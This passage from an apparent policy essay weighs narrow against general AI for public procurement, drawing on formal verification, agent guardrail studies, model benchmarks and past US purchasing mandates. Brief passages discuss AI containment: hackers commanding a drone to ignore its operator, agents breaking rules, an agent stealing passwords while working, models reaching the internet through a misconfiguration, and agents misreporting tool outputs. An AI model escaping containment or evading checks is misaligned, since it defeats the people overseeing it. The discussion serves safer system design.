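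The statement is harder to protect, because no checker can determine what people meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a short example. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows Lean would spot that, but a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of the standard library. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a hurried reader might well have assumed so.

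A valid Lean proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity when translating mathematical prose into formal language. The Lean proof still establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't show that the prose is right. Similarly, if a council bought "verified" software, the verification wouldn't cover any claims in the supplier's brochure that went beyond the formal specification.

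Mathematics is also unusually easy to verify, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on physical conditions. Ordinary software comes fairly close, since it interacts mostly with other software and hardware that engineers can describe precisely. A power grid is harder to verify because its behavior depends on things like the weather and whether a generator fails.

### A helicopter with an untrusted camera

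The best evidence that proofs can protect a working machine comes from the US military's research agency, DARPA. The US government had wanted verified computers since the 1980s, but for a long time nobody could verify software complex enough to be useful. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a DARPA project that began by letting professional hackers attack several vehicles. The hackers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

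The project's researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, including about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the software couldn't misuse memory in the ways that attackers often exploit, and that it would discard any message without valid credentials. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter. The hackers had six weeks with the full source code but failed to break in. The proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers couldn't touch the machine. They didn't cover radio jamming, which could stop messages from arriving.

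The researchers next protected a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot, but left most of its software unverified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes seL4, a core of only 10,000 lines of code that controls what every other program on a computer can access. Its proofs guarantee that programs in separate compartments can interact only through channels the designers allow. The camera software went into a separate compartment. The project gave the hackers control of that compartment, including during a flight with two test pilots aboard, and they got no further, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding.

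The same method works for software that makes decisions. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for autonomous drone missions, unchanged, inside a compartment on seL4. The test was a simulation, but it suggests that a government could put a general agent behind a verified boundary without first verifying the agent.

The DARPA project's tools might have prevented some of the trouble in 2026, when Anthropic's models reached the real internet because of a configuration error. The tools generate a system's configuration from its design and prove that the two match, but they can't help if the design itself includes the wrong connection. A boundary also doesn't control what an agent does through the channels it is allowed to use. An agent that may send email can send a disastrous one without violating anything that was proved.

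### Rules for an agent with one job

For agents, then, somebody also has to limit what passes through the permitted channels. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how often ordinary software rules, which they call symbolic guardrails, can do this. For example, an airline's booking agent may have instructions never to cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. The model may ignore that rule if it is only in the instructions, but can't break it if the booking system checks the date and refuses the cancellation.

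Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks presented as tests of agent security or safety. Of these, 61 per cent gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24 per cent gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five contained checkable rules for an agent's general behaviour, and all five were for agents that work in a single domain.

That is some of the best evidence that narrowness helps with verification. If the five were scattered at random among the 80 benchmarks, the chance that all of them would fall among the 25 for domain-specific agents would be about 1 in 450. The five aren't independent, since four of them concern customer service. But the pattern is also to be expected, because an airline can list what its booking agent can do and write a rule for each action, while nobody can make such a list for an agent that operates a whole computer.

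The researchers then examined the rules for three agents, which handled customer service, a car's voice assistant and medical records. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74 per cent, and nearly all of those needed only a simple check. The share was 94 per cent for the car and 60 per cent for medical records. (A language model wrote most of the medical rules, so the last figure may not reflect what a hospital would want.)

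Agents broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks when the rules appeared only in their instructions. Upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the customer-service benchmark reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52 to 20 per cent, which is still far too many for an airline. Software checks eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. When a check blocks an action, the agent can try something else, where it might otherwise have finished the task wrongly.

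The remaining rules concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. One barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types that exact word, but it would then also refuse a customer who asks for "my money back". The airline has to choose between a rule that a program can enforce and one that matches what the airline intends.

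These agents were narrow because of their tasks and permissions, though the models inside them were general. The checks would have worked equally well with a different model.

### Narrow tasks that nobody can specify

A narrow job isn't always easy to specify. The mammography program in the Swedish trial did one thing, but no formula defines which patterns of pixels are cancer, which is why developers train a neural network to find it. Researchers could prove that the program always returns a score between 0 and 1, or that tiny changes to an image won't change its answer much. Neither proof would show that the program finds tumours, but the trial provided evidence that it does.

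Driverless cars are in between. The requirement "don't hit anyone" is clear enough, but proving that a car meets it takes a model of how pedestrians behave. The proof would be of little use if the model assumed that nobody steps out from behind a parked van.

The number of possible inputs adds to the difficulty of verifying a leading general model. A request of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10^5,000 forms, and nobody can state precisely what a good answer to each would be. A smaller model has the same problem if its job is to give advice in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues see no way yet to give strong assurances about frontier models, but they think formal verification could establish particular properties of scaffolds, containment measures and AI-written code. These are more promising targets than the model because they are ordinary software.

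### What should public money favour?

When people can specify the result they want, governments should favour checkable results over narrow systems. A water company that needs a secure firewall, for example, should care about the specification, the assumptions behind it and the proof that the firewall meets it. Requiring a narrow system to write the firewall would rule out some of the best tools without making the proof any stronger.

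Checking the result doesn't make the process safe, however. An agent could produce a perfect firewall and still steal passwords while working on it. The agency or its supplier has to run the agent where it can do little damage, and the general agents of 2026 were harder to confine this way than narrow programs. So a narrow system can be the better purchase even when two bidders offer equally good proofs.

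For much public work, an agency can't specify what a correct result is, but it can often specify which actions are forbidden. A benefits office can ensure that no AI agent closes a case without an official's approval, even though it can't define a fair conversation with a claimant. In such cases, the agency should buy a system for a narrow task, give it few permissions, and enforce the rules in the agency's own software. Whether the underlying model is narrow matters much less. When identifying an error takes judgement, as in reading scans, an agency needs trials and follow-up, which are easier if the task is narrow.

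Good specifications are scarce, and writing them may be a better use of public money than building specialised models. Ammann expects that as AI takes over searching for proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Some choices in a specification are political, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and who should bear it. AI companies have no particular authority to make those choices, while public bodies already make many of them, such as when they set frequency limits for a power grid.

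## Do narrow systems keep up with general ones?

An agency that insists on a narrow system may end up with a worse one. In mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems within about a year, while in weather forecasting general models hardly compete with specialised ones. In medicine, how well narrow systems keep up depends a lot on whether the task involves text or images.

### Mathematics

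Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students attempt six very hard problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language for writing and checking proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds, but other problems took up to three days, while students have nine hours for all six.

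A year later, a version of the company's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the students' time limit, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI got the same score, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). By 2026 the contest was too easy to tell the best systems apart. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports perfect scores for two Chinese companies. An investor also gave that year's problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the mathematics start-up Axiom, and all four got full marks.

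The scores do not compare purely specialised systems with a purely general one. AlphaProof trained on about a million problems that a version of Gemini had translated into formal language. The Gemini model that won gold had extra training in theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to draw on, and some tips about Olympiad problems. So a general model did better than systems built for the purpose, but its specialised preparation may have helped.

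*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and general systems more directly, on harder mathematics. The general models work in a simple loop, with no instructions on how to break the problem into parts. The model edits a Lean file, sees any errors, and submits the proof to a checker. If the checker rejects it, the model summarises what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or the money runs out.

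One test has 100 research problems that mathematicians had already solved on paper. AlphaProof had solved 50 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model that anyone can download, also solved 50 with a spending limit of about $0.30 per problem, and 64 with a limit of $4.89. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. On a set of advanced algebra problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 and Leanstral 1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, solved 34.

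AlphaProof is older than the models that beat it, so the comparison is a little unfair. But ARIA cancelled its planned specialised team because it expected general models to catch up like this. DeepMind's newer prover, AlphaProof Nexus, is a workflow built around a language model. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a simple loop using the same model did at least as well as AlphaProof Nexus, at no greater cost.

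### Medical questions and medical images

A doctor who needs to look something up can ask a general chatbot or a clinical product such as OpenEvidence, which answers from the medical literature. Two studies in mid-2026 compared them and reached opposite conclusions.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a study by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas. They compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. On 500 exam-style questions, the general models got between 90.2 and 97.4 per cent right, and the clinical products got 89.6 and 88.4 per cent. On HealthBench, a test of agreement with expert clinicians, the general models scored 77 to 88 points and the clinical products 61 to 63. Twelve clinicians, who didn't know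 which system wrote each answer, also rated the general models higher on 100 real questions from doctors.

Peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on answers to the published tests, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. That objection makes the 100 real questions the most useful part of the study. OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because it had refused their request for access to its product for an in-house system. The lead researcher stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

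In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. They rated OpenEvidence, a medical tool, above the general models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five measures, including accuracy and the quality of sources. They judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0 per cent of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only about 1 in 80 of the doctors it emailed completed it.

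The two studies may disagree partly because their questions came from different places. The NYU team took its 100 questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service, while Feng, Patel and colleagues took most of theirs from OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a doctor who uses both kinds of product, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do this, each study used the kind of question that people already bring to the product it found better.

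A hospital could reasonably buy either kind of product for looking things up. But neither study measured whether patients did better, and OpenEvidence's maker doesn't disclose which model it uses, so its success may owe a lot to a general model. When researchers compare the models themselves, general ones tend to do better on text. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 language models on medical cases and found that general models consistently beat those specialised in medicine, although the medical models did well for their size.

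Specialised models do better with images. Google's MedGemma 1.5 is a small model adapted for medicine from the company's general model Gemma. In a test on three-dimensional chest scans, it scored 26.9 out of 100 and the general Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 8.5, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The measure penalises both missed findings and false alarms. MedGemma 1.5 led even though it hadn't trained on scans from this collection, but neither score is good enough for a hospital to rely on. Specialisation also made MedGemma 1.5 worse at general reasoning.

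*Super-Generalist* (2026) reports a similar pattern on abdominal scans, where general models consistently did worse than methods that add knowledge from specialist models. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) concludes that general models can't yet replace purpose-built AI in mammography, the field of the successful Swedish trial. GPT-5 scored roughly 10 to 40 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on some medical tests, so the gap may be closing. But the smaller GPT-5 Mini slightly outperformed GPT-5 on several sets of images, which suggests that a bigger model isn't enough by itself.

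*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the type of image they were trained for, while general models were a workable alternative for rare types. A hospital that buys a specialist model for each common type of scan will still have some images that none of those models can read.

### Weather and proteins

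The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs one of the best narrow systems in public service. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) was trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979. The ensemble version uses the present state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then uses each prediction to make the next, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

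According to ECMWF (2025), when AIFS went into daily use, it outperformed the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The lower energy use matters because forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the forecast is. The centre now issues 51 such variations together.

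General language models are not close to replacing specialised forecasting models. *Zephyrus* (2025) states that they can't reason about large grids of weather data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found no good evidence that language models predict how a series of numbers will continue more accurately than specialised models do. In one experiment it describes, researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

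AIFS still gets its starting conditions from the older physics-based system, which combines measurements from satellites and weather stations. When ECMWF upgraded the physics system in May 2026, the existing AI ensemble did worse with the new starting data, so the centre had to retrain the AI model and replace both systems on the same day. Even an excellent narrow model can perform worse when the systems that supply its data change, so its owner has to budget for maintenance as well as the purchase price.

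Specialised models also still appear to lead in predicting protein structure. AlphaFold compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close in the folded protein. AlphaFold also learned from many thousands of structures measured in laboratories. A general agent can run AlphaFold, but there is no good public evidence that a chat model can match it unaided.

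### What the bitter lesson predicts

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Chess researchers spent years trying to program their understanding of the game into computers, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on enormous amounts of search. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems, which helps for a while, until a simpler method does better.

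Sutton's "bitter lesson" is about general *methods*, which can produce very narrow systems, though people often cite it as a reason not to build narrow AI. AIFS only forecasts the weather, yet it fits the lesson well because it learned from data what physicists had spent decades writing into equations. The lesson is a good reason to doubt a product that depends on hand-written expertise, but it doesn't imply that a chatbot will eventually forecast storms better than AIFS.

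Another argument for general systems is that they can outperform specialised ones in their own field, as happened with BloombergGPT. The financial data company Bloomberg announced this 50-billion-parameter language model in March 2023. About half of its training text was financial, including documents the company had collected over decades, and it beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. But GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier and hadn't built for finance, soon beat BloombergGPT's published scores on several of the same tests. GPT-4 was probably also trained with far more computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from breadth.

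Breadth can help because skills transfer. A model that has learned to follow a long argument in one subject can use that ability on a company report. Similarly, the networks in Michaud's odd-or-even puzzle learned the hard version only after practising easy ones. The developer of a general model can also spread its cost over more customers. If 100 million people pay for a model that cost $1 billion, each has to cover $10. A company that sells only to 10,000 radiologists would have to charge each of them $100,000 to cover the same cost.

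Transfer helps much less when the data look nothing like text. An atmosphere on a grid or a scan made of hundreds of slices needs a network designed for that kind of input, and reading more books adds little. Specialised training also works very well when a system can practise cheaply against something that gives reliable feedback. Go has exact rules, so AlphaGo could learn from games against itself, and weather records show what happened after each past state of the atmosphere. (Lean gives reliable feedback too, but general models can use it just as well, so it didn't protect the specialised provers for long.)

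Narrow systems also have an advantage in tasks that require fast responses and few errors. A driverless car has to brake within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for a model to generate written reasoning first. A company that sells one such system can spend its whole testing budget on one set of failures. A general model's developer has to divide its attention among thousands of uses, and in most of them an occasional mistake is acceptable.

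The bitter lesson also has exceptions so far. AIFS needs physics, and the best-known geometry systems combine learning with hand-built rules for geometric reasoning. One of these, TongGeometry, outperformed its American competitors in less than half the time and with simpler computers, according to Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026).

Moalla and colleagues defend the lesson, but even they found that a simple loop works well only with good engineering around it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in an earlier simple loop, but overtook it in the new one on the same budget because it could use Lean more efficiently. A specialised supplier may therefore be worth paying to connect a general model to the right data and checks, even if its own model would never be competitive.

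### Is narrow cheaper?

Narrow models are often much cheaper to run because they can be small. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of the small version of MedGemma. The larger models often performed better overall, but MedGemma beat much larger general models on some image tasks. A clinic that reads thousands of similar images has little reason to pay for a general model's unrelated abilities.

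But small general models are cheap too. *Numina Fuse* (2026) compared seven models on 52 small steps from mathematical proofs. Each model solved 45 to 52 of them, but the cost per solved step varied more than tenfold. The designers therefore use inexpensive models to search for proofs and a leading model to direct the work.

Another way to save money is to try a cheap model first and call a better one only if it fails. If the cheap attempt costs c, the better model costs C, and the cheap one succeeds in a share p of cases, the average cost is:

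c + (1 − p) × C

This is lower than C whenever p is greater than c/C. Trying a model that costs a twentieth as much first saves money on average if it succeeds more than 5 per cent of the time. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports the cost of proving 1,325 theorems about software. Using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 alone cost $1,792. Trying OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna first reduced the recorded total to $643, or $0.48 per proof, though the true figure is a bit higher because some sessions left no usage record. This approach took longer, and the theorems Luna failed to prove cost about 9 per cent more than if Opus had tried them first.

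The formula assumes that recognising a failure costs almost nothing. Lean can check a proof that cheaply, but a benefits office has no such checker for a letter to a claimant. If an employee has to read every letter to check whether the cheap model's draft is good enough, her time may cost more than the better model would have.

Small language models are most useful for routine steps with an obvious right answer, such as copying a date from a form or sending a letter to the correct department. Training one on an agency's own examples may make it more accurate. But most of the savings come from the model's small size, so price alone isn't a strong reason to insist that a product be narrow. The price of a given level of ability also keeps falling. DeepSeek's cheap model matched AlphaProof, which had been among the best mathematical systems in the world two years earlier, for about $0.30 per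 problem.

### When a general agent uses a narrow model

Narrow and general systems increasingly work together. *Zephyrus* describes a language-model agent for weather science that can't interpret raw weather data well, so it writes short programs that call a forecasting model, a climate simulator and a database of past weather. The agent interprets a user's question, asked in ordinary language, decides which model to run, and bases its answer on the specialised models' output.

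The same arrangement is appearing in hospital research software. *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) studies how a healthcare agent should choose among 55 models for chest X-rays, including 17 that diagnose disease and 19 that write reports. Xu and colleagues see a similar role for language models in forecasting. A language model can read about a new policy or an outbreak before its effects appear in the figures, and pass that information to a specialised forecaster.

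A government that funds narrow tools may also make general agents more useful. How much this strengthens general agents depends on whether the two compete for the same customers. If a health service pays for a clinical reference product, its doctors may stop subscribing to a general chatbot, and some money moves away from general AI. But chatbots don't compete with weather models, and an agent that can run a better weather model and explain the results is worth more to farmers and airlines. Public money for the weather model therefore increases demand for general agents.

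General agents can use narrow tools, which is a real weakness in the case for steering if the aim is to slow those agents down. It matters less if the aim is to limit the harm they can do, since a weather forecast won't do much to help an agent steal passwords. ECMWF publishes its AI software and model openly, so any agent can use them, which seems fine for weather. For a more sensitive tool, such as one for protein design, the agency funding it could restrict access to named researchers and refuse automated requests.

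Specialised components may also make agents easier to control, as with Aguirre's composite systems. A general model that can call a good X-ray reader doesn't need to be as capable itself, and people can test the reader separately. But the model can still choose the wrong tool or misreport a tool's answer.

### What does a buyer give up?

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects that limits on the size of AI models would lead companies to make smaller systems "better, more diverse, and more specialized". This is already happening in imaging and scientific prediction without such limits. There is less reason to expect it in work that depends on language and reasoning, because general models have repeatedly overtaken specialised ones there.

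The table gives a rough judgement for late 2026. It covers only how well a system does the job and what it costs, not safety. The rows about text will probably go out of date first.

| Task | What a buyer loses by insisting on a narrow system | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Little, and probably gains | Language models can't match AIFS on numerical data |
| Predicting protein structures | Little | General agents still run specialised models |
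| Reading common types of medical scan | Little, and probably gains | Specialists lead, and small models are cheap to run |
| Driving a vehicle | Little | The successful products are already narrow |
| Sorting letters or copying data from forms | Little | Small models are good enough, though a small general model may be just as cheap |
| Looking up medical facts | Unclear | NYU's researchers and Feng, Patel and colleagues reached opposite results |
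| Reading rare types of medical image | Possibly a lot | Specialists do poorly outside the images they trained on |
| Analysing financial or legal documents | Probably a lot | Broad language skills transfer, as GPT-4's results in finance suggest |
| Proving theorems or verifying software | A lot, except perhaps in geometry | General models solve more problems, often for less money |
| Writing and repairing large programs | A lot | The leading coding agents run on general models |
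| Open-ended research, or casework across several departments | No narrow product exists | The job itself requires many kinds of task |

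## What happened when governments required safer or standard computer systems?

A public body may choose to pay more or accept somewhat weaker performance to get a narrow AI system, but this changes the direction of AI only if suppliers respond by building more such systems. The US government tried several times in the 1980s and 1990s to get this kind of response from computer companies, telling agencies to buy secure operating systems, software written in a particular programming language, networks that followed an international standard, and office machines that saved electricity. The security rule is the closest precedent because officials hoped it would turn formally verified systems into ordinary commercial products.

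### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s, many people could use one computer at once from separate terminals. The US military wanted to keep Top Secret data on machines that people with lower clearances also used, but its experts warned that no existing computer could do this safely. The military first paid contractors to build secure operating systems (the software that controls a computer's memory, files and users). Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes how the Defense Department changed its approach in the late 1970s. The department planned to publish graded criteria, evaluate commercial products against them, and count on customers to want the higher grades. The criteria came out in 1983 and were called the Orange Book after the colour of the cover.

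| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed to reach C1) | – |
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Data carry labels such as "Secret", and the system enforces clearances | 28 |
| B2 | Enforcement covers the whole system, which has a clear structure | 6 |
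| B3 | A separate core handles security, with a convincing argument that it works | 5 |
| A1 | A formal proof shows that the design meets a mathematical model of security | 4 |

The counts are Lipner's, and they include repeat evaluations of some products, as well as a few databases and network components.

Even A1 required a proof only of the design, and nobody had to prove that the finished program matched it. The authors had planned a further grade, A2, for proofs about the code, but dropped it because the technology wasn't ready. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, cite a project in which highly trained specialists verified between two and six lines of code per working day. At that rate, 10,000 lines would take one person roughly 7 to 20 years. (That is about the size of seL4, which researchers did later verify, and AI has since made proofs much cheaper.)

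The Orange Book expected suppliers to start at C2 and move up. B1 was nicknamed "training wheels" because companies were expected to move on to the higher grades soon. By 1990, however, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had completed evaluation at B2 or above. Three products had reached B1 and 12 had reached C2. Multics and SCOMP are weak evidence that the policy worked, because a 1982 draft of the criteria had already used both as examples.

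Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a major computer manufacturer, nearly added a third. It began planning a high-security system in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984. The developers were confident that the system could earn an A1 rating, but full testing with outside users didn't start until late 1989. By then the hardware it ran on was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newest machines, and many customers were replacing shared computers with individual workstations. Export controls would also have made the system hard to sell, even to close NATO allies. DEC cancelled it in 1990 because the company didn't expect enough buyers.

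Lipner made that decision as a manager at DEC, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users, so his account of the market partly defends his own judgement. But Honeywell's experience supports him. It sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5 per cent more of the market than B3 would. Honeywell did no more formal proofs and aimed for B3.

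### Why so few suppliers climbed

Agencies often said they wanted secure computer systems but didn't buy them. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 report, looked at 30 federal invitations to bid from 1989. Only 13 specified the official security standards, and five had no security requirements. The sample was small, but sellers similarly reported that agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available, did the job and worked with their existing equipment.

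Purchasing rules sometimes stopped agencies from requiring more secure systems. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls an Air Force attempt to require a B2 operating system. The procurement officer discovered that only Multics could qualify in time, declared the requirement anticompetitive, and refused to allow it. Suppliers were waiting for agencies to demand B2, but this agency couldn't do so until more suppliers offered it. Other customers asked for A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, which did not exist. Schaefer had been chief scientist of the centre that awarded the grades, but he could not persuade its director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product from their own approved list.

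A few customers had to cover the whole cost of developing secure products, as with AI models built for a small profession. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products were expensive and out of date, so buyers chose ordinary ones, and the small market kept prices high.

Companies also couldn't predict what grade their products would get. The 1982 draft had named IBM's security software RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. Lipner remembers the dispute was about whether new files might contain leftovers from deleted ones, while Schaefer says IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off the activity log. The evaluators treated their rulings on unclear wording as case law, and the rulings always seemed to add requirements, which insiders called "criteria creep". A single ruling could take from weeks to years. Many evaluators were recent graduates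 with less experience than the developers they were judging.

The centre also evaluated products only after companies had built them, so a newer version was often already on sale by the time the rating arrived. A network security system called Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

People who did use high-security systems often found them exasperating. To prevent leaks, these systems stop a program that has read a Top Secret file from writing to files that people with lower clearances can read. On ADEPT-50, a military system from the 1960s with a similar rule, a new file took on the highest classification of anything its user had opened in that session. Only people with permission to read all of those files could open the new one, so users soon shut out their colleagues by accident. Lipner reports that in a later experiment with military email, a system built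 on the Orange Book's security model was almost unusable.

Private companies had little reason to accept this. Most had no security clearances, so they had no use for labels that enforced them. Banks worried more about people altering records than reading them. They might have liked strong evidence that a simple system worked, such as A1's level of proof for C2's features, but the Orange Book didn't offer that combination because each grade bundled more features with more evidence. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) gives two reasons for bundling: it made the grades easy for buyers to understand and gave suppliers a few clear targets.

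### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 the government set a more modest goal. A new directive required agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on any shared computer that held classified or sensitive information. Officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92".

Suppliers responded to this requirement. Evaluators completed 20 evaluations at all grades from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, though the busiest year was 1994. Most large suppliers submitted their standard operating systems, so an agency could comply without looking for a special product. It would have had trouble finding a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation.

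It is less clear that the computers became safer. Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added the C2 features anyway. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and disabled floppy drives, which is not how most people used it. In the late 1990s outside researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products were no better at resisting attack than others. In 2014 the body running the American evaluation scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

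The rule therefore got companies to add features and obtain a certificate. An AI buyer could easily end up with a similar result: many products labeled "narrow" or "human-controlled" and little evidence of what the label prevents.

### Ada

Ada was a better programming language than its sales suggest. In the 1970s, by a widely cited estimate, Defense Department software used at least 450 languages and dialects, which made it expensive to maintain. The department had experts design Ada as a common language, required it for critical new systems in 1983, and extended the requirement to most of its new software in 1987.

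The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) judged that Ada gave the military better weapons software at a lower lifetime cost. The panel admitted that the data were incomplete, and it included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products. Still, few people seem to have disputed that Ada suited systems that must respond instantly and not fail.

Ada never caught on outside the Defense Department. One estimate put its share of all American computer applications at 2 per cent. The early compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, were slow, unreliable and expensive, and few leading universities taught the language. Meanwhile, the commercial software industry grew so quickly that the department's share of the market shrank, even though its needs did not shrink. By the 1990s a military payroll office could build its systems on commercial databases and networking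 software, but most of these came from companies that used other languages, and requiring Ada made them harder to use.

A project that wanted to use a language other than Ada needed a waiver from a very senior official. The armed services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, although most requests succeeded. Yet in 1994, of the critical software written in languages of Ada's general type, only a third was in Ada, and 22 per cent was in C, which had never been on the approved list. Some of that code was older than the requirement, but the National Research Council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process. Other managers feared that asking for a waiver would make them look bad, so they used Ada where it made no economic sense.

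The panel recommended that the department keep requiring Ada for weapons software, support it with about $15 million a year, and drop the requirement for everything else. The department instead dropped it for all software. Paige (1997) announced the change in a memo of 29 April, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, which told managers to consider Ada alongside other languages and said they no longer needed waivers. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reports that the government then decided to close the office that supported Ada at a cost of about $4 million a year. American weapons systems still contained about 50 million lines of Ada.

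### The networks that agencies bought but didn't use

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a family of international standards that let computers from different manufacturers exchange email, files and other data. From 15 August 1990, American agencies had to specify OSI when they bought networking products. One aim, according to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), was to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products.

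The government already had a lot of equipment that used TCP/IP, the internet's protocols. *GOSIP*, a trade report from March 1991, described the purchasing rule as forcing TCP/IP into retirement, but also quoted the view that TCP/IP would stay popular for some years because its products were available and proven.

The rule let agencies buy other networking products as well. According to a history quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), many network administrators also noticed that the rule covered what they bought but didn't prohibit them from using something else, so they kept running TCP/IP. The government removed the requirement in May 1995 (Federal Register, 1995).

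An administrator who switched from TCP/IP to OSI while others did not would have had trouble communicating with them. Because a network is more useful when more people use it, each buyer has a good reason to wait unless a purchasing rule moves a large part of the market at once.

### Energy Star and the secure telephone

The order to buy energy-saving computers was much more successful. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that switched to a low-power state when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to make sure, within 180 days, that the personal computers, monitors and printers they bought met the standard. Agency heads could grant exemptions case by case, for example if compliant machines weren't available or cost much more. By the end of the decade, most new computers and nearly all new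 monitors and printers on the American market qualified for the label.

Manufacturers could comply cheaply because they had already developed ways to save power in laptops. Private customers got lower electricity bills at little or no extra cost, and anyone with a meter could check the result. Some manufacturers had joined the voluntary programme before the order, so federal purchasing does not account for all of the programme's success. The savings were also smaller than the labels implied, because many office computers with a sleep mode never entered it.

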